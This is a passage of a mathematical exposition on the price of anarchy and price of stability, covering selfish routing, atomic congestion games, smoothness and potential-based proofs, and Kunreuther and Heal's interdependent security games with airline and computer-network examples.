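Summing over all roads gives $C(f) \le C(f^*) + \tfrac14 C(f)$, so $C(f) \le \tfrac43 C(f^*)$. In Pigou's example every step holds with equality, because the narrow road has no fixed delay, it carries exactly half as much traffic in the optimum as in equilibrium, and the wide road is empty in equilibrium.

Roughgarden and Tardos's original proof was longer and used marginal costs. Its first step is to halve the equilibrium traffic on every road. The marginal cost of an additional driver is then $2a(f_e/2) + b = af_e + b$, which is the old equilibrium delay, so the halved pattern is optimal for half the traffic. This pattern costs at least $\tfrac14 C(f)$. Each driver in the other half adds at least the marginal cost, and together they add at least $\tfrac12 C(f)$, so the optimum for all the traffic costs at least $\tfrac34 C(f)$.

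The rectangle also gives a bound below $4/3$ if every road's delay when empty is at least a fraction $\eta > 0$ of its equilibrium delay. The triangle then has at most $1-\eta$ times the height it could otherwise have, so the bound falls to $4/(3+\eta)$. For example, if congestion at most doubles the delay on every road, the equilibrium costs at most $8/7$ of the optimum, or about 14% more.

The theorem also limits Braess's paradox. Any traffic pattern that is possible after some roads close was also possible before, so closing roads cannot reduce the total travel time by a factor of more than the price of anarchy. With affine delays, the reduction is at most a quarter. The same limit applies to a mechanical version of the paradox, in which a weight hangs from a system of strings and ideal springs and rises when somebody cuts a taut string. Roughgarden and Tardos showed that no amount of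 cutting can bring the weight closer to its support than three quarters of the original distance.

Roughgarden's survey includes a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for choosing which roads to close can always get within a factor smaller than $4/3$ of the best result, even with affine delays and a single origin and destination. With affine delays, leaving every road open already guarantees a factor of $4/3$.

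### Steeper delays

Only the last step of the geometric proof used the shape of the delay function. For other functions, let $\beta$ be the largest share of the large rectangle that the small one can cover:

$$\beta = \sup_{c,\,v,\,y} \frac{\big(c(v)-c(y)\big)\,y}{c(v)\,v}.$$

The same argument gives $C(f) \le C(f^*) + \beta\,C(f)$, so the price of anarchy is at most $1/(1-\beta)$. For polynomials of degree at most $d$ with nonnegative coefficients, the worst case is $c(x) = x^d$. With $v = 1$, the share is $(1-y^d)\,y$, which is largest at $y = (d+1)^{-1/d}$. This gives

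$$\beta = \frac{d}{(d+1)^{1+1/d}}, \qquad \text{PoA} = \left(1 - \frac{d}{(d+1)^{1+1/d}}\right)^{-1}.$$

Pigou's example with a delay of $x^d$ on the narrow road attains the bound for every $d$. All drivers take the narrow road in equilibrium, and the table shows how many take it in the optimum.

| Degree $d$ | Share on the narrow road in the optimum | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.333 |
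| 2 | 0.577 | 1.626 |
| 3 | 0.630 | 1.896 |
| 4 | 0.669 | 2.151 |
| 10 | 0.787 | 3.512 |
| 100 | 0.955 | 18.33 |

Transport planners usually model delays with polynomials of degree 4, for which the price of anarchy is at most 2.151. Wang, Shao and Wu (2026) note in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* that the ratio in real networks stays far below such worst cases.

For large $d$, the price of anarchy grows in proportion to $d/\ln d$. When a road's delay rises very steeply with traffic, removing a few drivers relieves almost all the congestion. In the optimum, a share of roughly $(\ln d)/d$ of the drivers takes the wide road, which takes an hour, and everyone else needs only $1/(d+1)$ hours. The total cost is about $(1 + \ln d)/d$, compared with 1 at equilibrium. The optimal cost tends to zero as $d$ grows, so no bound on the price of anarchy holds for all delay functions.

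A comparison with heavier traffic works for all of them, however. Let $g$ be an optimal pattern for $1+\beta$ times as much traffic between every origin and destination. Scaling $g$ down by $1+\beta$ gives a pattern for the original traffic, so the variational inequality and the definition of $\beta$ yield

$$(1+\beta)\,C(f) \;\le\; \sum_e c_e(f_e)\,g_e \;\le\; C(g) + \beta\,C(f),$$

and therefore $C(f) \le C(g)$. With affine delays, selfish drivers spend no more time in total than an optimally routed population 25% larger. Since $\beta$ is never above 1, doubling the traffic is enough for any delay functions, a result that Roughgarden and Tardos had proved earlier by another method.

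### Why two parallel roads are enough

Roughgarden (2002) proved in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology* that the worst case in large networks is no worse than in two-road networks like Pigou's, even though drivers with different origins and destinations get in one another's way at many places. This is because the definition of $\beta$ involves a single road, and one can turn the worst road into a two-road network with the same ratio.

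Take a delay function $c$ and amounts $v$ and $y$ that attain the share $\beta$. Put a road with this delay function next to a road that always takes $c(v)$, and send $v$ units of traffic. Everyone taking the congestible road is an equilibrium, at a cost of $v\,c(v)$. If a planner leaves only $y$ units there and moves the rest, the cost is

$$y\,c(y) + (v-y)\,c(v) \;=\; v\,c(v) - \big(c(v)-c(y)\big)\,y \;=\; (1-\beta)\,v\,c(v).$$

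The ratio is $1/(1-\beta)$, which matches the upper bound for all networks. (If no amounts attain the supremum exactly, the ratio can still come as close to the bound as one likes.)

The construction needs a road with a constant delay. If the class of delay functions contains no constant functions, but contains functions with every positive value of $c(0)$, many parallel roads with little traffic on each can replace the constant-delay road. If every delay has the form $ax$, no such replacement exists, and the price of anarchy is 1 instead of $4/3$.

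The method also covers computer networks, where the delay on a link with capacity $u$ is often modelled as $1/(u-x)$, the average time in a simple queue. This grows without limit as the traffic approaches the capacity, so a finite bound requires some spare capacity. If every link has a capacity of at least $u$ and the total traffic is at most $R < u$, Roughgarden's bound is

$$\frac12\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{u}{u-R}}\right).$$

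It equals 1.5 when the total traffic is three quarters of the smallest capacity, and 5.5 when it is 99%.

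## Routing with finitely many players, and how bounds are proved

When each driver has a negligible effect on delay, all equilibria have the same social cost. If there are only a few players and each adds noticeably to the delay on a road, equilibria can differ in social cost. The price of anarchy and the price of stability can therefore differ too, and theorists use different methods to bound them.

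### Atomic congestion games

In an atomic congestion game, finitely many players share a set of resources, such as roads. A strategy is a set of resources, for instance all the roads on a route. If a resource $e$ has $x$ users, each of them pays $c_e(x)$ for it. Write $x_e$ for the number of users of $e$ in an outcome $s$. Player $i$ pays the sum of $c_e(x_e)$ over the resources in its strategy $s_i$, and the social cost is

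$$C(s) = \sum_e x_e\, c_e(x_e).$$

Suppose two cars must choose between Pigou's two roads. The wide road always takes two hours, and the narrow road takes as many hours as there are cars on it. If both cars take the narrow road, each needs two hours and neither driver would save time by switching, so this is an equilibrium with a total travel time of 4 hours. If the cars split up, the total is 3 hours. This is also an equilibrium, because the driver on the wide road would still need two hours after joining the other car on the narrow road. The price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 4/3.

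Robert Rosenthal, who introduced congestion games in 1973, found a potential function for them:

$$\Phi(s) = \sum_e \sum_{k=1}^{x_e} c_e(k).$$

This potential is the counterpart of the Beckmann potential for players who cannot be divided. A player who leaves a resource $e$ with $x$ users removes the term $c_e(x)$, its old cost there, and a player who joins a resource $e$ with $x$ users adds $c_e(x+1)$, its new cost there. When a player moves, the potential therefore changes by exactly as much as that player's cost. An outcome with the lowest potential is a pure equilibrium, so every atomic congestion game has a pure equilibrium.

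The convexity argument from the nonatomic game does not apply here. An equilibrium need not minimise the potential, and even outcomes with the same potential can have different social costs, as in the two-car example, where both equilibria have potential 3.

### Smoothness

A proof about the price of anarchy has to relate an equilibrium $s$ to an optimum $s^*$ that may look nothing like it. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, first presented in 2009, identified a pattern that many such proofs share. Imagine that player $i$ switches from its strategy in $s$ to its strategy in $s^*$ while everybody else stays put, and let $d_i$ be what it then pays. Do the same for every other player, each time starting from $s$. A game is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth if, for every two outcomes $s$ and $s^*$, these payments satisfy

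$$\sum_i d_i \;\le\; \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s).$$

If $s$ is an equilibrium, no player gains by its switch, so $C_i(s) \le d_i$ for every player and

$$C(s) \;\le\; \sum_i d_i \;\le\; \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s).$$

When $\mu < 1$, rearranging gives

$$C(s) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\, C(s^*).$$

The proof for nonatomic routing has the same form, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = \beta$.

For affine costs $c_e(x) = a_e x + b_e$ with $a_e, b_e \ge 0$, let $y_e$ be the number of users of $e$ in the optimum. A player who switches to $e$ finds at most $x_e + 1$ users there, counting itself, and $y_e$ players make that switch. Hence

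$$\sum_i d_i \;\le\; \sum_e \big(a_e(x_e+1) + b_e\big)\, y_e.$$

The rest of the proof is an inequality about whole numbers:

$$y(x+1) \le \tfrac53 y^2 + \tfrac13 x^2 \qquad \text{for } x, y = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

For $y = 1$, the inequality reduces to $(x-1)(x-2) \ge 0$, which holds for every whole number $x$ but fails between 1 and 2. Applying the inequality to each resource shows that the game is $(5/3, 1/3)$-smooth, so the price of anarchy is at most $(5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2$. The whole difference from the nonatomic bound comes from the $+1$. Without it, the inequality $yx \le y^2 + \tfrac14 x^2$ would be enough, and the bound would be 4/3.

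### Three players who reach 5/2

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005) proved the bound of 5/2 in *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games*, and another group proved it independently. The paper also gives a game that attains the bound. In the smallest version, three players, each with two strategies, share six resources, and the cost to each user of a resource equals its number of users.

| Player | Short strategy | Long strategy |
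|---|---|---|
| 1 | $h_1, g_1$ | $g_2, h_2, h_3$ |
| 2 | $h_2, g_2$ | $g_3, h_1, h_3$ |
| 3 | $h_3, g_3$ | $g_1, h_1, h_2$ |

If all three players use their short strategies, no resource is shared and each player pays 2. The total of 6 is optimal because every strategy contains at least two resources. If all three use their long strategies, each $g$ has one user and each $h$ has two, so each player pays $1 + 2 + 2 = 5$ and the total is 15. If player 1 then switches to its short strategy, it becomes the third user of $h_1$ and the second user of $g_1$, and still pays $3 + 2 = 5$. The long strategies therefore form an equilibrium, and the ratio is $15/6 = 5/2$. Every resource has one user in the optimum and one or two in this equilibrium, which are exactly the cases where the whole-number inequality holds with equality.

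The optimum is also an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone to its long strategy would share all three resources and raise its cost from 2 to 6. The price of stability of this game is therefore 1, and a planner could avoid the entire loss by recommending the short strategies.

The construction works for three or more players, while for two players the worst ratio is exactly 2. If all $n$ players have the same strategies, the bound falls to $(5n-2)/(2n+1)$, which is about 1.86 for three players and approaches 5/2 as $n$ grows. Correa, de Jong and colleagues showed that this bound is also tight for road networks where everyone has the same origin and destination, settling a question that had been open for a decade.

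A bound on the total gives little information about the player who is worst off. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias describe a road with several stages, which one driver must travel from end to end while other drivers each travel a single stage. Suppose there are ten stages, with nine local drivers in each. Every stage has one short path, which takes as many minutes as it has users, and nine long paths, each of which takes ten minutes for a driver alone. In one equilibrium, everybody takes the short paths. The total is then 1,000 minutes, compared with a minimum of 750, so the ratio is only 4/3. But the through driver needs 100 minutes. If the local drivers each took a different long path, no trip would take more than ten minutes. For affine costs, the corresponding ratio for the longest trip can grow in proportion to the square root of the number of players.

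### Why the bound covers more than Nash equilibria

Smoothness has to hold for all pairs of outcomes, though the proof above only used it when $s$ was an equilibrium. Roughgarden exploits the surplus. Suppose a mediator draws $s$ from a coarse correlated equilibrium. A player's strategy in the optimum, $s^*_i$, is a fixed strategy that does not depend on the draw, so by definition no player expects to gain by committing to it. Averaging over the draws gives

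$$\mathbb{E}[C(s)] \;\le\; \sum_i \mathbb{E}[d_i] \;\le\; \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, \mathbb{E}[C(s)],$$

and the same bound follows. It therefore holds for mixed and correlated equilibria too. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias had first obtained only about 2.618 for mixed equilibria of linear congestion games, and Christodoulou and Koutsoupias then proved 5/2 for correlated equilibria in their second paper of 2005. Roughgarden's argument explains why the number did not change.

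The same argument also covers players who never reach an equilibrium. Suppose they repeat the game every day and, in the long run, no player's average cost exceeds what its best fixed strategy would have cost against the others' actual choices. Simple learning rules achieve this. The average social cost then exceeds $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ times the optimum by at most an error that vanishes over time, even if the players' choices keep cycling. If players instead accept costs up to $1+\varepsilon$ times that of their best alternative, the bound for affine games becomes $5(1+\varepsilon)/(2-\varepsilon)$ for $\varepsilon < 2$. A tolerance of 10% raises it from 2.5 to about 2.9.

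Roughgarden proved that, for congestion games, the smoothness method, despite its generality, gives bounds as strong as any proof tailored to pure equilibria. For any set of allowed cost functions, the best smoothness bound equals the worst ratio among pure equilibria.

Smoothness proofs can fail to give tight bounds for narrower classes of games. When each player can choose any single resource and costs are affine, the pure price of anarchy is 4/3. No smoothness proof can show this, because its bound would also apply to mixed equilibria, which can be worse. In Roughgarden's example, four players choose among six resources, each with a cost equal to its number of users. In a pure equilibrium, each player uses a separate resource and has a cost of 1. In the mixed equilibrium where each player chooses uniformly at random, a player shares a resource with 1/2 other players on average, so the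 expected cost is 3/2.

Some games are not smooth. Suppose players build links to one another and each incurs an infinite cost if the network is disconnected. When one player switches from their equilibrium strategy to their strategy in the optimum, the network may become disconnected, which makes the left side of the smoothness inequality infinite. Theorists have instead bounded the price of anarchy of such games by choosing hypothetical switches to fit the equilibrium.

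### The potential method for the price of stability

The best equilibrium of a game is usually hard to identify. It costs no more than the equilibrium with the lowest potential, though, so a bound on the latter is enough. For affine costs, Rosenthal's potential is

$$\Phi(s) = \tfrac12 C(s) + \tfrac12 \sum_e (a_e + b_e)\, x_e.$$

The last sum is at most $C(s)$, since $x \le x^2$ for whole numbers. The potential therefore lies between $C(s)/2$ and $C(s)$, like the Beckmann potential for affine delays. By the same argument, an outcome $s$ that minimises the potential has at most twice the social cost of an optimum $s^*$, so the price of stability is at most 2.

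This proof ignores the fact that $s$ is an equilibrium. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias combined both facts. Dropping the subscripts, they are

$$C(s) + \sum (a+b)\,x \;\le\; C(s^*) + \sum (a+b)\,y,$$

$$C(s) \;\le\; \sum a\,xy + \sum (a+b)\,y,$$

where the upper line compares potentials and the lower one adds up the players' equilibrium conditions. Adding the two lines and using $xy + 2y - x \le \tfrac18 x^2 + 2y^2$ gives $2C(s) \le \tfrac18 C(s) + 3C(s^*)$, and hence a ratio of at most 8/5.

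Caragiannis, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in *Tight Bounds for Selfish and Greedy Load Balancing*, weighted the two inequalities differently. They multiplied the comparison of potentials by $\sqrt3/2$ before adding, which lowers the bound to $1 + 1/\sqrt3$, or about 1.577. This bound cannot be improved, because Christodoulou and Koutsoupias had already constructed games whose ratios approach it as the number of players grows, reaching 1.54 with ten players. Each player in these games has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do, so neither a recommendation nor private advice from a mediator would improve the outcome.

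Caragiannis and colleagues also studied clients who each choose one server to run a job on, from those open to them. This restriction lowers the price of stability to 4/3 but leaves the price of anarchy at 5/2. An example with two clients and two servers shows that 4/3 is the best possible bound. Either client may use either server, and a server with $x$ clients costs each of them $x$ if it is the first server and $(2+\varepsilon)x$ if it is the second. In the only equilibrium both clients use the first server, for a total cost of 4, while splitting up would cost $3 + \varepsilon$. The potential method cannot prove the upper bound here, since some equilibria have a lower potential than the optimum and still cost more than 4/3 times as much. Instead, they start from the optimum and let clients move one at a time, always from the highest-cost server that some client wants to leave. They show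 that the equilibrium reached this way costs at most 4/3 times the optimum.

| Affine costs, pure equilibria | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible drivers | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| Finitely many players | 5/2 | about 1.577 |
| One server per client, from the client's own list | 5/2 | 4/3 |
| One server per client, all servers open to all | 4/3 | 4/3 |

### When sharing lowers the cost

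In the network-building games of Anshelevich and colleagues, each additional user of a link lowers the others' costs. Christodoulou, Chung and colleagues point out in *On the Price of Stability for Undirected Network Design* that these are also congestion games, but with costs that fall as users are added. The potential is $\sum_e c_e H_{x_e}$, where $c_e$ is now the price of the whole link and $H_k = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/k$. It is at least the social cost and at most $H_n$ times as much, so the price of stability never exceeds $H_n$. This bound is about 5.2 for 100 users, and it is tight in networks of one-way links. The price of anarchy can be as high as $n$, so both ratios grow without limit as users are added, even though sharing lowers costs. Both stay below a constant in affine congestion games, where sharing raises costs.

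If users can travel links in both directions, the bound of $H_n$ is too high, but the exact price of stability is unknown in general. For two players, Christodoulou and colleagues proved that it is 4/3, compared with 3/2 for one-way links. *Improving the H_k-Bound on the Price of Stability* (Disser, Feldmann and colleagues, 2012) gave the first bound below $H_n$ for any number of players, though only by a tiny fraction. In *An H_{n/2} Upper Bound on the Price of Stability* (2014), Mamageishvili, Mihalák and Montemezzani lowered the bound to roughly $H_{n/2}$, which is about 0.7 below $H_n$ for large $n$. The worst example they knew of had a ratio of only about 2.25.

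Li (2008), in *An O(log n/log log n) Upper Bound on the Price of Stability*, showed that when all users share a destination, the ratio grows at most in proportion to $\log n/\log\log n$. A constant bound holds if every node also has a user, and Freeman, Haney and Panigrahi (2016), in *On the Price of Stability of Undirected Multicast Games*, extended it to networks in which no link joins two nodes without users. In 2016, nobody knew whether a constant bound holds for every network with a shared destination.

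### Bounds by linear programming

Researchers can now search for the worst game by computer, as *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hill, Collins and Brown, 2026) explains. The ratio does not change if each player keeps only the strategies it uses in the worst equilibrium and in the optimum, so two strategies per player are enough. For each player, a resource then belongs to the equilibrium strategy, the optimal strategy, both or neither. With $n$ players, this gives $4^n - 1$ types of resource, excluding the type that nobody uses.

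The unknowns are the coefficients of each type's cost function. Every player's cost is linear in these unknowns, and so is the condition that no player gains by switching to its optimal strategy. The program fixes the equilibrium cost at 1 and minimizes the optimal cost. If the minimum is $p$, the price of anarchy is $1/p$. Rescaling the three-player game to an equilibrium cost of 1 gives an optimal cost of $6/15 = 0.4$, so the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is $1/0.4 = 2.5$.

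The solution gives the exact ratio for the chosen number of players and kind of cost function, along with a game that attains it. The method also works with tolls, which only change the costs in the switching condition. But in this form the program has over a million types of resource for ten players. Hill and colleagues also use the program to prove that players in a worst case are always indifferent between their equilibrium and optimal strategies, as they are in the three-player game.

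### What the methods need from a game

Smoothness gives a useful bound only if other players' choices don't raise the cost of a player who switches by too much. Affine congestion games help in two ways. First, adding one user to a resource already in use at most doubles its cost per user. Second, a player who joins a resource with $x$ users incurs a cost of $a(x+1) + b$ there and raises the others' total cost by $ax$, so the cost it imposes on others never exceeds its own.

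The doubling limit depends on $b$ not being negative. A road with a delay of $x - 0.99$ takes a lone driver 0.01 hours and each of two drivers 1.01 hours. Piliouras and colleagues proved that allowing such roads makes the price of anarchy unbounded, even with two players and with every delay positive and rising. Steep costs also raise the price of anarchy, because a second user multiplies a cost of $x^d$ by $2^d$. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias showed that for polynomial costs of degree $d$, the price of anarchy grows like $d$ to a power proportional to $d$, far faster than the $d/\ln d$ growth in nonatomic routing.

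The price of anarchy also depends on how a player's own cost relates to the harm it does to others. In the lake game with $n$ factories, a factory that dumps its waste adds 2 to its own cleaning bill and $2(n-1)$ to the others' bills combined. One more dumper at most doubles anyone's cost, but the price of anarchy is $2n/3$ because each dumper harms every factory on the lake.

Security games can lack both properties. Suppose $n$ companies play the patching game, where patching costs 1, and each loses $L > 1$ if any of them fails to patch. If all the others patch, one company's failure to do so multiplies their costs by $1 + L$. If nobody patches, a company that patched alone would pay $1 + L$, so smoothness requires

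$$n(1+L) \;\le\; \lambda n + \mu n L.$$

It follows that $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ is greater than $L$. No other proof could give a constant bound either, because the price of anarchy in this game is $L$, which can be arbitrarily large.

The potential method fails here in another way. The game's potential is 0 when everyone patches, rises by $L - 1$ when one company stops, and falls by 1 each time another follows. With 20 companies and $L = 10$, it is $-10$ when nobody patches. This is the equilibrium with the lowest potential, and it costs 200, although everyone patching is also an equilibrium and costs 20. Bounding the cost of the lowest-potential equilibrium relative to the optimum therefore cannot give a bound below 10 in this game, where the price of stability is 1.

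Even a fixed loss per player does not guarantee a constant bound, because one unprotected node can endanger more players as the network grows. In the inoculation game, where a virus spreads through the unprotected nodes of a graph, the price of anarchy can grow in proportion to the number of nodes. Bounds for security games therefore have to depend on the size of the loss, the number of players or the shape of the network.

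## Interdependent security: protect or not, when neighbours can pass on the loss

The general proof methods give no useful bounds for security games, but many of these games are small or symmetric enough to solve directly. The standard one is Kunreuther and Heal's model, the source of the airline example. They had in mind the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988. Terrorists had checked in a bag containing the bomb at Malta, and the bag changed planes at Frankfurt and London. According to Kunreuther and Heal, neither airport inspected it, because each assumed that the airport of origin had done so.

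### Two thresholds

The general model replaces the airline figures with letters. Each of two players either pays $c$ for protection or goes without. An unprotected player suffers a direct loss of $L$ with probability $p$ and passes on a loss of $L$ to the other player with probability $q$. As with the airlines, protection stops only losses that start with the player who buys it, and a player who is hit twice still loses only $L$. The table gives one player's expected cost.

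| | Neighbour protects | Neighbour does not |
|---|---|---|
| Player protects | $c$ | $c + qL$ |
| Player does not | $pL$ | $pL + (1-p)qL$ |

Subtracting within each column gives the gain from protection before its price. It is $pL$ if the neighbour protects, and

$$pL + (1-p)qL - qL = pL(1-q)$$

if the neighbour does not. The factor $1-q$ is the probability that the neighbour passes nothing on.

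Regardless of what the neighbour does, protection is worthwhile if it costs less than $pL(1-q)$ and not worthwhile if it costs more than $pL$. Between these costs, protecting is worthwhile only if the neighbour also protects, so both protecting and neither protecting are equilibria.

The planner instead protects both players when $c$ is below $(p+q-pq)L$, the expected loss of a player when neither has protection. Protecting only one is never best, because $c$ would have to be above $(p+q)L$ for it to beat protecting both and below $(p+q-2pq)L$ for it to beat protecting neither.

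Kunreuther and Heal's first working paper uses $L = 1000$, $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.2$, which put the players' thresholds at 80 and 100 and the planner's at 280.

| Price of protection $c$ | Pure equilibria | Price of stability | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | Both protect | 1 | 1 |
| 80 to 100 | Both protect, or neither does | 1 | $280/c$ (3.5 down to 2.8) |
| 100 to 280 | Neither protects | $280/c$ (2.8 down to 1) | $280/c$ (2.8 down to 1) |
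| Above 280 | Neither protects | 1 | 1 |

At the price they chose, 95, the price of anarchy is about 2.95.

### Why the ratios jump

The price of anarchy jumps from 1 to 3.5 as $c$ passes 80, because a bad outcome becomes stable. The price of stability jumps from 1 to 2.8 as $c$ passes 100, because the good outcome stops being stable. A small change in $c$ barely changes anyone's cost in any given outcome.

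At each threshold, a player is indifferent about protecting itself, but its choice still greatly affects its neighbour's expected cost. Suppose that $c = 80$ and neither player has protection. A player who bought it would gain nothing but would reduce the neighbour's expected cost from 280 to 100. If instead $c = 100$ and both players have protection, a player who dropped it would lose nothing but would add 200 to the neighbour's expected cost. The ratios jump at the thresholds because the externality does not shrink as the private incentive passes through zero.

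Past each jump, the ratio falls as protection gets more expensive, which is easy to mistake for a better outcome. When neither player protects, each pays 280 whether protection would have cost 101 or 250. The ratio falls from 2.77 to 1.12 only because the planner's alternative has become more expensive.

When $c$ is between 80 and 100, a player should protect if it thinks the neighbour will do so with a probability above $(c-80)/20$. At a price of 95 it needs to be more than 75% confident, and a player who thinks the neighbour is equally likely to protect or not will pay at most 90. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each player protects with exactly this probability, but its cost lies between those of the two pure equilibria, so it affects neither the price of anarchy nor the price of stability.

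### How large the ratios get, and how often there are two equilibria

The price of stability just above the upper threshold is

$$\frac{(p+q-pq)L}{pL} = 1 + \frac{q(1-p)}{p}.$$

The ratio depends mainly on the size of the passed-on risk $q$ relative to the direct risk $p$. With $p = 0.001$ and $q = 0.2$, it is about 201. For computers, Kunreuther and Heal assume that $q$ is at most $p$, since a machine must catch a virus before it can pass it on. Under that assumption, the ratio for two players stays below 2.

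Two equilibria can exist only under the assumption that a second loss adds nothing. If losses added up, an unprotected player with an unprotected neighbour would expect to lose $pL + qL$, and protection would save $pL$ whatever the neighbour did, so the cost of protection would have a single threshold at $pL$. Players would still harm each other, and in the example both ratios would equal $300/c$ for $c$ between 100 and 300, but a planner could not improve the outcome by coordinating expectations.

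This makes the coordination problem less important for airlines than the example suggests. The range of prices with two equilibria has width $pqL$, which is a fraction $q$ of the upper threshold. For bombs on aircraft, $q$ is tiny. If it were one in a million, the two thresholds would differ by a millionth of the upper one, and nearly all the inefficiency would come from prices above $pL$, where the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Kunreuther and Heal justify the assumption that losses do not add up partly by saying that the probabilities are too low for more than one event to matter. But if two losses almost never coincide, it hardly matters how one counts the second. The coordination problem is sizeable only when the total risk from others is large, which happens most easily when there are many of them.

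### More players

Suppose $n$ identical computers share a network, and each unprotected one infects any given other with probability $q$, independently. If $k$ of the others have no protection, a player escapes all of them with probability $(1-q)^k$. It expects to pay $c + L - L(1-q)^k$ with protection and $L - L(1-p)(1-q)^k$ without. Protection therefore saves

$$pL(1-q)^k.$$

Everyone protecting is an equilibrium if $c$ is below $pL$, as before. Nobody protecting is an equilibrium if $c$ is above $pL(1-q)^{n-1}$, which shrinks towards zero as the network grows. No pure equilibrium has some players protecting and others not. Each protected player would face one more unprotected neighbour than each unprotected player does, and so would have less reason to protect than the players who chose not to.

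The table keeps $L = 1000$, $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.2$.

| Computers | Lower threshold | Cost to each if nobody protects | Price of anarchy at $c = 95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 280 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 41 | 631 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 13.4 | 879 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 987 | 10.4 |

The price of stability at $c = 95$ is 1 in every row. With twenty computers, even if protection cost as little as 1.5, there would still be an equilibrium in which nobody bought it, and the total cost of that equilibrium would be more than 600 times the optimum.

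Airlines behave differently because a bomb explodes only once. Kunreuther and Heal assume that a dangerous bag goes to just one of the other airlines, so each of them receives it with probability $q/(n-1)$. The lower threshold is then

$$pL\left(1 - \frac{q}{n-1}\right)^{n-1},$$

which rises slightly with $n$ and approaches $pLe^{-q}$. It is 81.7 for ten airlines, and the price of anarchy at $c = 95$ is 2.8, a little less than for two. A virus does damage everywhere it goes, while each additional airline only spreads the same number of bombs more thinly. Fire falls in between. An insurance agent told Heal that a serious fire in a block of flats usually destroys its own floor and damages two floors above and two below. In a tall building, $k$ therefore stops growing once it covers the nearby flats.

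In all these versions, a loss can spread only one step. A computer infected by its neighbour cannot infect others, so the model understates the danger on networks where infections travel further.

### Tipping and cascades

If nobody protects even though everybody would be better off if all did, getting a few players to protect may be enough to make all the rest want to protect too. Kunreuther and Heal call this tipping.

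With ten identical computers and a price of 50, a player wants protection if at most three others lack it, since $100 \times 0.8^3$ is 51.2 and $100 \times 0.8^4$ is about 41. Six players must therefore have protection before the other four will buy it. At a price of 15, one protected player is enough to tip the other nine into buying. At 95, nine must be protected before the last will buy, so tipping adds only one player.

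By the same arithmetic, the good equilibrium can be fragile. At a price of 50, it survives if three players drop out, but if a fourth does, everyone else drops out too, whether there are ten players or a thousand. Zhuang and Bier (2005), in *Subsidized Security and Stability of Equilibrium Solutions in an N-Player Game*, study a version in which attacks arrive at random over time. They measure an equilibrium's stability by the share of players who can switch without making anyone else want to follow, and find that larger systems are less stable. A price of stability of 1 is therefore less reassuring on a large network, where a few careless players can undo the optimal equilibrium.

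When players differ, protection may spread from one player to the next, which Kunreuther and Heal call cascading. Take four computers with the same risks as before. An owner gains 51.2 from protection when the other three computers are unprotected, 64 when one of them is protected, 80 when two are, and 100 when all three are. Suppose protection costs the four owners 55, 60, 75 and 95. Nobody buys it at first, because each would have to pay more than 51.2. If the first owner gets it for any reason, the second owner's gain rises to 64, so the second buys it. The third owner's gain then rises to 80, so the third buys it, and this raises the fourth owner's gain to 100, so the fourth buys it too.

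Players can also differ in how much harm they do. In an example from Kunreuther and Heal, each of three airlines loses 1,000 if a bomb explodes on its plane. Airlines 1 and 2 can each screen bags for 85, and airline 3, which passes on dangerous bags far more often, can do so for 200. If none screens, airlines 1 and 2 expect to lose 433 each and airline 3 expects to lose 352. Screening is worth only 63 to airline 1 or 2 if neither of the other airlines screens. Once airline 3 screens, screening is worth at least 90 to each of them, so both screen whatever the other does. When all three screen, total cost falls from 1,218 to 370.

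Kunreuther and Heal have a government or an airline association compel airline 3 to screen first. Compulsion is unnecessary if airline 3 can publicly commit to screening. When it takes the others' choices as given, it does not screen, because screening alone would raise its cost from 352 to 390. But if it knows that the others will follow, it can expect to pay only 200. The bad equilibrium therefore persists only if the airlines choose simultaneously or nobody believes the first mover.

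Kunreuther and Heal proved that, under some symmetry assumptions, the smallest group able to tip everyone else into protecting themselves consists of the players who do the most harm to others, regardless of what protection costs those players. No such group exists if losses add up, because one player's protection then doesn't affect what another gains from protecting.

### Finding the equilibria

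In real networks, both the players and the risks they face vary. Kearns and Ortiz (2003), in *Algorithms for Interdependent Security Games*, gave each pair of players its own probability of passing on a loss and studied how hard the equilibria are to compute.

An algorithm can find one pure equilibrium in time that grows with the square of the number of players. It first checks whether everyone protecting or nobody protecting is an equilibrium. If neither is, some players have a dominant strategy. The algorithm fixes their choices, which leaves a smaller game of the same kind, and repeats the check. If each player poses the same risk to every other player, though that risk may differ from player to player, another algorithm finds all equilibria, including mixed ones, in polynomial time.

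When each player can harm only its neighbours on a graph, deciding whether there is a pure equilibrium in which some of the players make given choices is NP-complete. This holds even if no player can harm more than three others.

This result matters less for the two ratios than it might seem, because they need only the best and worst equilibria, and the hard cases are those in between. One procedure starts with everyone protected and lets players drop out whenever that saves them money. Each departure makes protection less worthwhile for the rest, so nobody wants to return, and the process stops at the equilibrium with the most protection. Kunreuther and Heal used this procedure to prove that a pure equilibrium exists, and credited the idea to a conversation with Kearns. Starting with nobody protected and letting players join leads to the equilibrium with the least protection. Since protection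 never harms anyone else in this model, the equilibrium with the most protection is the cheapest pure equilibrium for every player, and the one with the least is the most expensive.

Kearns and Ortiz also simulated the airline game with data from 35,362 reservations made on one day in August 2002 across 122 carriers. They used passengers' changes of airline as a proxy for transferred bags. Every carrier had a direct risk of 0.01, and screening cost 0.009 of the loss, so screening saved money only if the chance of a bomb arriving from another airline was below 10%. Each carrier started with a random level of investment and adjusted it step by step to reduce its cost.

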